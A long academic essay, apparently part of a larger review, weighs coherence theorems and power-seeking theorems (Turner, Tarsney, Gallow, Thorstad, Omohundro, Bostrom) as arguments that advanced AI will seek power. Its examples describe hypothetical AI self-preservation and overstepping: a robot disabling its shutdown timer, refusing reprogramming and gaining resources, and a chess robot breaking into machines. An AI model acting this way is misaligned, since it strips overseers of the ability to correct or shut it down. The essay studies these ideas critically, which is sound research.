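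One can read Yudkowsky as claiming only that expected utility is the right model for a system that already pursues outcomes. Shah does not dispute this, since he thinks the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should choose. We can also learn about a particular system from the theorems once we specify what it needs and what it can waste. For example, a bacterium searching for food has limited energy, and biologists could test whether it uses that energy efficiently. The argument fails when someone applies it to an AI knowing only that the AI is intelligent.

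### Options that an agent cannot compare

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in 2023. He argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning that no theorem shows that an agent must be representable as maximizing expected utility or else risk pursuing dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they concern beliefs. For instance, someone who gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70% would swap an apple for a bet that pays 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 1.04$. Wald's theorem connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

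Shah replied that some coherence theorems clearly exist. He gave one about an agent that can state what it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If nobody can money-pump this agent, its preferences are transitive. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem but said its conclusion was much weaker than expected utility maximization. They were partly arguing about what to call a coherence theorem. Shah agreed with Thornley on the more important point, that the arguments give no good reason to assume completeness.

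An agent with incomplete preferences can still choose whenever it has to, because it can choose arbitrarily between things it cannot compare. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can have either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, as it would for one of two equal piles of cash. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

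The three options are the egg with a dollar, the egg alone, and the album. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and has no preference between the album and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the album the same utility as both the egg with a dollar and the egg alone, and those two must have different utilities.

The agent now seems open to exploitation. It could swap the egg and dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley's solution is a rule that the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading away the egg and dollar, the agent refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, since it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

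Thornley argues that, even in a longer series of trades, the rule won't force an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could force it to act against its preferences only if B is worse than A and C is worse than B. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, so an agent that planned ahead would not have turned down A.

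### Can a capable agent keep its gaps?

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the axioms as requirements of rationality. He thinks money pumps make a compelling case for completeness, transitivity and independence, and a weaker one for continuity. Completeness is especially important because his pumps for the other axioms assume it.

Gustafsson's argument for completeness relies on what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. When the agent holds the album and can have the egg alone, the dollar is already gone, so taking the egg can't be irrational. Yet ending up with the egg alone was irrational, because the agent could have kept the dollar as well. He concludes that the mistake was giving up the egg and dollar. He turns this into a general requirement and uses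 it to build another money pump, in which an agent with incomplete preferences cannot avoid a sure loss while choosing rationally at every step.

Thornley's rule violates separability because an agent following it must remember the options it has turned down. Perhaps that makes the agent irrational in Gustafsson's sense. But a prediction about AI needs a different premise, that advanced systems will ignore the options they gave up earlier. It isn't clear why they would, since remembering those options is easy and protects them from money pumps.

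An agent without such a memory could follow a policy John Wentworth suggested in 2019 and refuse every swap unless it prefers the new item. This protects the egg and dollar, but it can also make the agent miss a gain. Suppose the agent has only the egg, and can swap it for the album and then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. It refuses the first swap because it doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so it never gets the dollar.

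Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) offers a rule for choosing between whole plans that covers both cases. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and follows one that was not already strictly worse than another of them. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule is invulnerable, meaning its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The agent's preferences can be incomplete and don't have to be fully transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference.

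He proves this for agents that replan at every step and for agents that use backward induction. It follows almost by definition for agents that choose a plan at the start and stick to it. The results also cover uncertainty about what will happen, but for agents that replan, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. So avoiding dominated strategies does not require complete preferences.

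By then Wentworth had changed his mind. He and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with incomplete preferences will want to complete them. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree:

| Utility | For David | For John |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sausage | Sausage |
| 3 | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
| 2 | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
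| 1 | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| 0 | Cheese | Cheese |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so their preferences as a pair are incomplete. John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would gain from a contract in which each sometimes gives up his veto, with the probabilities set so that they get anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often, and mushroom less often.

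Suppose that without the contract they end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. If the contract changes this to 20%, 30% and 50%, David's average utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell argue that as long as a gap of this kind remains, the pair can gain by closing more of it, so preferences are stable only if some utility function represents them.

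They call the argument intuitive rather than rigorous and list several problems with it. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. The argument also assumes that they have the same beliefs about which offers are coming, and it would need changes if the value of holding a particular pizza varied over time. Thornley mainly objects that the pair loses out because of the veto rule. An agent that chose among whole plans, as in Petersen's proof, would avoid plans that are worse by its own standards without needing to complete its preferences.

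Wentworth later questioned how much difference this makes, arguing that once such an agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen had likened the agent to a mule that cannot compare hay with water. When the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay, since it might go to the water tomorrow. Options that the agent hadn't thought of when it made its plan can fill some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proved that there is a limit to how many.

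The dispute matters because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. A system with no preference between an early and a late shutdown would have less reason to spend resources on influencing when shutdown happens. Wentworth worries that the system might still choose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then protect that plan. Petersen answers that gaps are only one part of Thornley's proposal, and that other conditions are meant to prevent this.

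More recent work is about how an agent with gaps should choose when it doesn't know what it will get. Suppose a coin toss has put the egg in one of two boxes and the album in the other. You can take the left box, or the right box and a dollar. The second choice gives you the same chances of an egg and an album as the first, with a dollar added to each. Yet whichever way the coin landed, you have no preference between what the two choices would give you, so taking the left box may also seem fine. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires you to prefer the right box and the dollar. If they are right, even an agent that can't compare eggs with albums must take the odds into account.

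However, knowing whether preferences must be complete doesn't tell us whether a system is dangerous. An agent that couldn't compare gold with silver but wanted as much as possible of each would still find mining equipment useful. Conversely, the randomly twitching robot from the previous section fits a complete set of preferences and is harmless.

The threat of loss also has no effect on a system that doesn't want anything. AI Impacts treats it as a pressure towards coherence, of unknown strength, on entities that already have preferences. The pocket calculator has none, and nobody can money-pump it. Nobody can money-pump a perfectly consistent utility maximizer either, so we can't tell whether a system has preferences from the fact that nobody can exploit it. If a system does have preferences over outcomes and they satisfy the axioms, the theorem shows how it must choose between gambles.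 Whether an AI system has such preferences depends on how it works and how its developers made it.

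## What instrumental drives and power-seeking require

According to premise 3 of the short argument in the first section, an AI system that prefers some outcomes to others and chooses well by its own standards will seek resources and try to preserve itself. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom popularized this idea, and Bostrom named it instrumental convergence because systems with very different final goals would converge on the same means. The reasoning is simple, but it depends on several unargued assumptions.

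### Deriving the drives

Imagine a robot that sorts one parcel a minute. Its utility is the number of parcels sorted by the end of a 100-minute shift. It predicts the result of each plan open to it and follows the best one.

A timer will cut the robot's power after 10 minutes, but the robot can spend the first minute disabling it. The robot will sort 10 parcels if it leaves the timer alone and 99 if it disables it. So it disables the timer, although its utility function has no term for survival.

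The drive for resources works the same way. Suppose there is no timer, and the robot can build itself a second arm, which takes 20 minutes and doubles its speed. It would sort 160 parcels with the second arm and 100 without it, so it builds the arm. If a technician then offers to reprogram it to sort letters, it predicts that, if reprogrammed, it would leave the remaining parcels unsorted. Its present utility function assigns no value to sorting letters, so it refuses.

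These derivations use five premises:

- Utility over later outcomes: the robot cares how many parcels end up sorted. If its utility were highest for carrying out a fixed list of commands, whatever came of them, it would touch the timer only if the list said so.
- Outcomes that depend on its later actions: if an identical robot would take over as soon as this one stopped, the two would sort 100 parcels between them, and disabling the timer would waste a minute.
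- A model of that dependence: a robot that didn't know what the timer does would have no reason to disable it.
- Actions chosen by predicted outcome: a robot could know what the timer does and still run a fixed sorting routine.
- A long enough horizon: in a 10-minute shift, disabling the timer would cost the robot a parcel, and the second arm pays off only in shifts longer than 40 minutes.

Even when all five conditions hold, whether an agent seeks power depends on its goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving itself would delay the delivery.

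The three readings of "agent" therefore support different conclusions about the drives:

| Reading | Self-preservation | Goal preservation | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |
| Utility-representation, with histories allowed | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow | Doesn't follow |
| Goal-pursuit | Follows if the outcome needs the system's later actions | Follows if a new goal would lead to worse results by the present one | Follows if the resources are worth more than they cost to get |

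The middle row changes if we restrict the utility function to scoring outcomes. A system that maximizes the number of sorted parcels in every situation, including the one with the timer, will disable the timer regardless of how the system works internally. But, as with Russell and Norvig's two taxis, watching the system on ordinary days wouldn't show that it maximizes sorted parcels in every situation.

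### Four outcomes and six histories

In the robot example, we knew the goal. Instrumental convergence is supposed to help us predict what a system will do even when we don't know its goal, and a smaller example shows how it could.

A machine can either switch itself off, which leads to outcome W, or keep running and then choose outcome X, Y or Z. Since we know nothing about its preferences, we draw a utility for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest utility. Three of the four are available only if the machine keeps running, so keeping running is best with probability 3/4.

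Now let utility attach to the machine's whole sequence of actions. Formal models often list actions for every step, even when those actions no longer have any effect, so there are three possible second actions after a shutdown as well:

| First action | Second action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (stop) | a, b or c | W in each case |
| 2 (continue) | a, b or c | X, Y or Z respectively |

This gives six action histories. If we draw a separate utility for each, the best history is equally likely to be on either branch, so the probability that continuing is best falls to 1/2. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappears, even though each action has the same effect as before.

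The result depends on counting the second actions of a machine that is switched off. Without them, there would be four histories, three of them on the continuing branch, and the probability would be 3/4 again. We include these actions because a utility function that can reward any action can also reward ineffective ones, though counting them may seem artificial.

Even when utility attaches to outcomes, the argument also requires that the machine can choose among the later outcomes and knows something about which action leads to which. Suppose the utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, and a random device picks among X, Y and Z after the machine continues. The machine then compares the utility of W with the average utility of the other three. That average is as likely to be below W's utility as above it, so the probability that the machine prefers to continue is 1/2. The same is true if the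 machine makes the second choice itself but has no idea which action leads to which outcome.

Costs matter as well. If continuing costs the machine an amount $c$ of utility, the probability that continuing is best is

$$\tfrac{3}{4} - c + \tfrac{c^4}{4}.$$

At $c = 0.25$ this is just over 1/2, so a penalty equal to a quarter of the range of utilities cancels nearly all of the tendency.

### The power-seeking theorems

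*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved much more general results of this kind. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step the system is in one of finitely many states, and the action it takes there determines the probabilities of the next state. Rewards depend only on the state and are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected total of these discounted rewards.

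They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and write the formal version in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from state $s$ when the reward function is $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for $s$, which the system gets whatever it does next, and averages the rest over a range of reward functions. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state that the system can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the system can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. In the example with four outcomes, if each outcome is a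 state that lasts forever, the machine has a POWER of 1/2 after stopping and 3/4 after continuing.

Turner and colleagues define an action as seeking POWER, compared with an alternative, if it leads on average to states with at least as much POWER. They use a symmetry argument to find out which actions are usually optimal. In our example, stopping is strictly best when W has the highest reward. Swapping the rewards of W and X then gives a partner reward function in which X has the highest reward and continuing is strictly best. No two reward functions share a partner under this swap, so at least as many make continuing best as make stopping best. Swapping W with Y or Z gives further partners, which is why the majority is three to one.

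"Most reward functions" has a technical meaning here. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to W, X, Y and Z in 24 ways. W gets the 4 in 6 of these, and X, Y or Z gets it in the other 18. A result holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, among the rearrangements of its rewards that favour one side or the other, at least half favour the side in question. Each rearrangement counts equally, but Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some than others, so the share of rearrangements isn't the probability that a developer will choose one of them.

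The shutdown result in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concerns policies that maximize average reward over an unlimited run. That average depends only on where the system ends up in the long run. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, while staying on usually leaves many other places to end up, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, but a living player can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, it is therefore best to avoid dying immediately. By contrast, if a system counts only the reward at the next step, and rewards are independent and identically distributed, it is as likely to prefer a state that leads nowhere else as one that leads to many others.

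The theorems apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and they require symmetries that irregular randomness can destroy. The option with more POWER is also not always the best one for most reward functions. POWER is an average over reward functions, so a detour that is much better for a third of them and slightly worse for the rest could raise POWER while being the wrong choice in most cases. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

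Turner (2022) drew a stronger conclusion in his dissertation, that since most agent goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. Moving from "most rearrangements" to "very probably" also requires the assumption that real systems will get their goals roughly as if a rearrangement were picked at random.

### What the utility function scores

Turner later examined how these results depend on what the utility function scores. In his example, a system watches a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on the image.

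A version with four pixels and three steps is small enough to work out by hand. Compare flipping pixel 1 first, which is fatal, with flipping pixel 2. The survivor has two more moves with four options each, so it can produce 16 sequences of images. These end in only 7 different final images, because flipping a pixel twice restores it and the order of flips doesn't matter. Assume that the images also show whether the system is still alive, and draw independent random utilities:

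| What utility scores | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Chance that surviving is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final image | 1 | 7 | 7/8 |
| Sequence of images | 1 | 16 | 16/17 |
| Sequence of images and actions | 16 | 16 | 1/2 |

With 50 steps, the second row would have $4^{49}$ possibilities after surviving, and survival would be better for almost every random utility function. The third row would still be 1/2. Turner concludes that the best behaviour for a typical utility function over both actions and observations looks like random twitching. Shah used the same kind of utility function to show that any policy maximizes something. So the fact that a system maximizes utility doesn't even make it likely to avoid shutdown, unless we restrict what utility can score.

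Turner still expects AI systems to have instrumental drives in practice, because people would want to give them structured goals rather than utilities drawn at random for every sequence of actions. He may be right, but this is a prediction about developers, which the theorems don't cover.

A comment on Turner's analysis gives an informal example from chess programs that score every position at random. In the reported tests, programs that looked further ahead beat those that looked less far, apparently because they kept choosing moves that left them with more legal moves later. Such a program plays random moves if it looks only one move ahead.

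In 2023 Turner added a warning that his analysis was correct in its narrow technical claims but irrelevant in practice to making AI systems do what people want. He wrote that real policies aren't optimal and that reward functions aren't goals. In training, a reward mostly serves as a signal for adjusting the network.

### Systems that are not optimal

One response to that problem is to drop the requirement of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers any procedure whose choices depend on an adjustable parameter. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if every parameter setting that makes it favour A can be rearranged into one that makes it favour B. If B is larger than A, there are more ways to redirect the procedure towards B, and most settings will lead to B.

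"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" gives the example of a procedure whose setting is a number from 1 to 6. It chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. The paper's theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses A, because no setting can redirect it. The paper also analyses the video game Montezuma's Revenge and speculates that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they become more useful.

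A die and a two-line lookup table are enough to implement the procedure in the numerical example. If B contains the outcomes in which the system stays on, the procedure "tends to seek power" in the theorem's sense, because most settings keep it on. But it has no goal, and if someone blocked its route to B, it would not look for another route. "Power-seeking" can therefore change meaning within an argument, just as "agent" can. A theorem about how results vary across settings doesn't show that a system will work to keep its power when someone tries to take it away.

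In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine how training affects these tendencies. They assume that training gives the system a goal, which is one of the many reward functions consistent with the rewards it received. The system then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or stay on. They show that the reward of the shutdown state can be swapped with that of a recurrent state, meaning one the system can keep visiting, without changing any reward in the training data. The system can enter the shutdown state only once.

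Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a reward repeated forever is worth ten times a single one, and ignore the time it takes to reach the recurrent state. If shutdown gives a reward of 20 and the recurrent state gives 1 per visit, shutting down is worth 20 and staying on is worth 10, so the system shuts down. After the swap, shutting down is worth 1 and staying on is worth 200, so it stays on. But a swap doesn't always turn a system that stays on into one that shuts down. If shutdown gives 5 and the recurrent state gives 1 per visit, the system stays on both before and after the swap. With positive rewards, swaps therefore favour staying on overall, provided $\gamma$ is high enough.

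This comes closer to how developers make AI systems, since the possible goals have to fit the training data. But it counts the goals that fit without showing which ones training tends to produce. It also assumes that the system learned a goal, so it can't be evidence that trained systems are agents in the goal-pursuit sense.

### More options, and more power

Gallow accepts that power, at least on some definitions, would help an AI achieve many different goals, but he denies that an AI is therefore likely to pursue it. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. The cost $c$ in our four-outcome example has the same effect.

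To test the idea, Gallow gives an imaginary superintelligence called Sia random desires about complete "worlds", which specify what she does as well as what happens. In any one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. When there are three or more, she is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility varies across possible desires as much as that world's utility does. If it could lead to any of four equally likely worlds, its expected utility is the average of their utilities, which varies only half as much. Because the predictable act's expected utility is more often very high or very low, that act is more likely to rank first among several, and also more likely to rank last.

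Gallow does find a tendency like the one in our example when Sia makes a series of choices. Each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With random desires she will probably wait on the first day, since that day's prize is only one of many. But he argues that a preference for more choices isn't a preference for survival. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so all else being equal she is likely to play.

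One reader objected that we can learn little about instrumental drives from Gallow's one-off decisions, since such drives are about getting into a better position for later, and that his models leave out actions like acquiring resources. Gallow answered that a richer model would have two opposing effects. There are more plans that begin by gaining power, which makes such a beginning more likely, but those plans also leave more to chance, which makes each of them less likely. He said he had no idea which effect would be larger.

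Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim. His random agent maximizes expected utility over final outcomes. Its utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and gives complete indifference a probability of zero. He defines power by the lotteries an agent can bring about. Here are four ways in which position P can give more power than position Q, with what he proves about each:

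| P gives more power than Q if | A random agent chooses P |
|---|---|
| P offers every lottery that Q offers, and others (inclusion) | More often than Q |
| P offers every lottery that Q offers and every slight variation on it (interiority) | With probability 1 |
| Inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | At least as often as Q |
| Interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | More often than Q |

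In the four-outcome example, continuing gives more power than stopping only in the third sense. W isn't available on the continuing branch, but it is if we relabel it as X. The general theorem guarantees only that continuing is at least as likely as stopping, although in this case we can calculate that it is three times as likely.

Tarsney argues that inclusion applies to survival if we idealize a little. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing. Inclusion also applies to free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns.

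Gallow had warned that claims like these can be true but uninteresting, since gaining an ability without giving anything up never makes an agent worse off, and this is as true of birthday candles as of power. Tarsney replies that the claims also have implications for risk-taking. If P gives more power than Q in the interiority sense, an agent that isn't completely indifferent will accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach P rather than Q, which can't be proved about birthday candles. However, he concedes that real options rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because nearly every action closes off something.

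He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. In the first, the agent can remove any one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, with the others at 1/12 each. An agent that gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the last a utility of 0 prefers the first position, with an expected utility of 1 against 11/12. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0 prefers the second, with 3/12 against 1/9. We can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

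Tarsney thinks this matters less if an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly all the agents in his model would find that tempting, unless they already expected something very good or would have to give up a lot to get it. If no AI could hope for that much power, as in a world with many powerful rivals, the theorems may be little help in predicting what an AI would do.

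Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks the more basic question of what it means for something to "promote" a goal. He argues that neither accounts based on raising probabilities nor accounts based on fit support dangerous instrumental convergence. Tarsney's model avoids the word by comparing the highest expected utility available from each position. This comparison is precise, but it applies only to systems that maximize expected utility. Tarsney assumes that the systems he models do so, but says he is sceptical of arguments that optimization would remove every other kind of system.

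### From some power to catastrophe

David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad writes that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Warnings about AI catastrophe depend on the third claim, and he argues that the theorems don't adequately support it.

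Part of his complaint is that the theorems of Turner and colleagues show that optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown, not that they tend to disempower people. Tarsney's broader definition makes it easier to show that agents seek power, since it counts survival as a form of power, but Tarsney agrees that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. In his example, some very deferential friends order a pizza, and each has absolute power over it because the others would go along with any topping that friend suggested. He expects conflict to be more likely when agents want different things and won't defer, but leaves it to others to work out when this leads one agent to disempower another.

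Thorstad also discusses an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. It divides the universe into regions, and the AI adds up its utility from each. The AI loses no utility by draining resources from a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region if the resources would produce more utility elsewhere. Whether people are safe therefore depends on how much the AI values the region they live in. The model shows what follows if the AI places no value on that region, but it gives no reason to expect this.

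Thorstad also objects that the theorems leave out the people who design AI systems. Showing that most rearrangements of a good reward function are bad would matter more if designers picked one at random. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they replied that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. That is plausible, but Thorstad's point is that it needs an argument, and counting rearrangements doesn't provide one. Krakovna and Kramar partly address this objection by requiring their systems' goals to be consistent with training. Thorstad adds that some of the threats in these models have simple technical fixes.

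Thorstad also finds it odd that the models treat an AI as clever enough to overpower humanity but represent its mind with simple reinforcement learning, and that they mostly ignore morality. Existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. Thorstad recognizes that understanding a moral reason doesn't guarantee acting on it, but he thinks anyone who predicts catastrophe should explain why moral reasons would have so little influence on such a system.

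Tarsney also considers the possibility that an AI might dislike seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, a dislike of power is no likelier than a liking for it, so power-seeking could still be more common overall. This reply depends on our ignorance, so it would fail if training reliably produced a dislike of power. Tarsney acknowledges that he hasn't shown that real systems' goals will be anything like random.

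Tarsney also points out that a probability need not be close to 1 to be alarming. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That seems right, but the theorems don't show that the probability is 50%. To estimate the probability, we would need to know what goals the system is likely to have and what it would have to risk to gain power.

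### Would a rational agent protect its goals?

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible of the drives on Bostrom's list. In his example, Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. She may also care whether her desires change, so *a* with her old desires and *a* with new ones are different outcomes. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping her desires, so if the three utilities are independent draws from the same distribution, she prefers to keep them with probability 2/3.

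An agent does not always have a reason to preserve its goals. Suppose Sia wants only to press the left button as often as possible. Pressing it changes her goal to pressing the right button as often as possible, and pressing the right button changes it back. She then has no reason to protect her present goal, since changing her goals is the best way to get the left button pressed.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the drive to preserve goals for a more basic reason. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to its ends, but doesn't require it to keep those ends. An agent should take the means to a goal while it has that goal, but once it gives the goal up, there is no longer an end it is failing to pursue. Abandoning a goal therefore doesn't make the agent instrumentally irrational at any point.

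A reply quoted on LessWrong's page for *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is that AI systems may well have preferences of a kind that protect themselves. If $V_0$ stands for what a system values now and $s_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$, such a system tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big].$$

The reply argues that developers will probably build systems that judge every later state by the values they have now, because humans are roughly like this, current AI systems seem to be a bit like this, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't.

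The parcel robot refused to sort letters because it scored the future by its present goal of sorting parcels. If we replace $V_0$ with $V_t$, the robot scores each moment by whatever goal it will have then. It now has no reason to refuse if it can sort letters as fast as parcels, and it has a reason to ask for the change if letters are quicker to sort. Both versions of the robot plan ahead and choose actions by their predicted results, so we can't tell from these features alone whether a system will protect its goals.

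## Whether well-known risk arguments confuse the two meanings

Writers' warnings about advanced AI depend on the systems having goals. Some writers include goals in their definition of AI, so their conclusions apply only to systems that fit the definition. Others state as a separate premise that AI systems will have goals, and argue for it. A writer who does neither, and who infers what a system will pursue from "this is an AI" or "this behaves as if it had a utility function", has used a word in two senses. Most of the best-known texts include goals in the definition, but several also contain sentences that a reader could easily take as proof that any advanced AI will have goals.

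### Omohundro's AI "of any design"

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claims that certain drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", including neural networks, genetic algorithms, theorem provers and expert systems. He uses "AI" to mean a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", so his claim is about systems with goals, not every program above some level of ability. He adds that any AI that is at all sophisticated will look ahead to the consequences of its actions and choose those it believes most likely to meet its goals.

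Given that definition, the drives follow much as they did for the parcel robot, with the same exceptions. But the definition covers less than the list of designs suggests. A theorem prover that searches for proofs without ever considering what its output will do to the world isn't an AI in Omohundro's sense, however good it is at mathematics, so his argument doesn't apply to it.

He was less careful when he presented the paper, though he had only ten minutes. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he begins by extending the argument to nearly all sufficiently powerful AI systems, "including all the systems we have discussed at this conference". He then defines an intelligent system as one that is "attempting to accomplish some goal" by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His opening claim is about real research projects, but he doesn't check whether they meet this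 definition, so he shifts from one meaning to the other.

Later in the talk, Omohundro cites the expected utility theorem as showing that "any agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" of some function, or else risk exploitation. Soon afterwards, he describes the utility function as something the AI writes down, stores and guards. He justifies the change by arguing that a system expecting to rewrite its own code has reason to make sure later versions serve its present goals, and that spelling those goals out helps. The argument is sensible for systems that already have goals and can predict the effects of changing themselves. The three-line vacuum program has no reason to write down a utility function, even though it also behaves as if it maximized one.

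Omohundro's main example is a chess robot that resists being unplugged and breaks into other machines. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the space it searches. A program that chooses among legal moves cannot choose to break into another computer, because that isn't a legal move. To build Omohundro's robot, someone would have to give the goal of winning to a system that also models computers, power supplies and people.

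One reply to this kind of objection describes how an ordinary chess program might take resources anyway. Suppose training lets the program adjust how widely it searches. A very wide search could exhaust the computer's memory, and the operating system might then shut down other programs to free some. The chess program would have more memory, search more positions and win more games, so training would reinforce the wide search. This could happen, and it could do harm, but the program wouldn't be pursuing resources. It wouldn't need to represent the other programs or have any goal concerning them. If a new operating system stopped shutting them down, the trained program would keep searching too widely until someone retrained it.

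Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of Omohundro's argument, avoids this confusion by starting with "a rational chess robot with a utility function" that rewards winning as many games as possible. By 2014, Omohundro had also added the premise that designers will be motivated to build systems that act approximately rationally. This is a separate, testable argument that AI systems will have goals.

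*AI prediction case study 5*, a post based on a paper Kaj Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote, divides Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI could develop the drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. The post accepts the weak claim because each step from playing chess to acquiring resources makes the AI better at its original goal. The strong claim needs further assumptions. An agent that others could exploit in theory may, like most people, lose very little in practice. It might also decide that becoming a strict utility maximizer is dangerous, since it could permanently lose anything it values but failed to include in its utility function. Like Shah, the post says calling an agent a maximizer is "not informative", and it adds that people still assume such agents will behave in particular ways.

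Summaries of Omohundro tend to leave out his definition. The EA Forum wiki entry *Basic AI drive* describes a basic AI drive as a tendency to expect in "virtually any AI system" unless its designers counteract it, so a reader who started there could reasonably conclude that Omohundro's claim covers systems such as spam filters.

### Bostrom and Russell

Bostrom (2012) states his assumption more openly in *The Superintelligent Will*. His argument for self-preservation begins "Suppose that an agent has some final goal", and he specifies that the goal must extend some way into the future. He also criticizes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one helps them achieve many of their goals.

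Unlike Omohundro, Bostrom doesn't rely on the threat of exploitation. When he discusses whether an AI would want to improve its own reasoning, he says that Dutch book arguments give no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from one's beliefs. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by being inconsistent.

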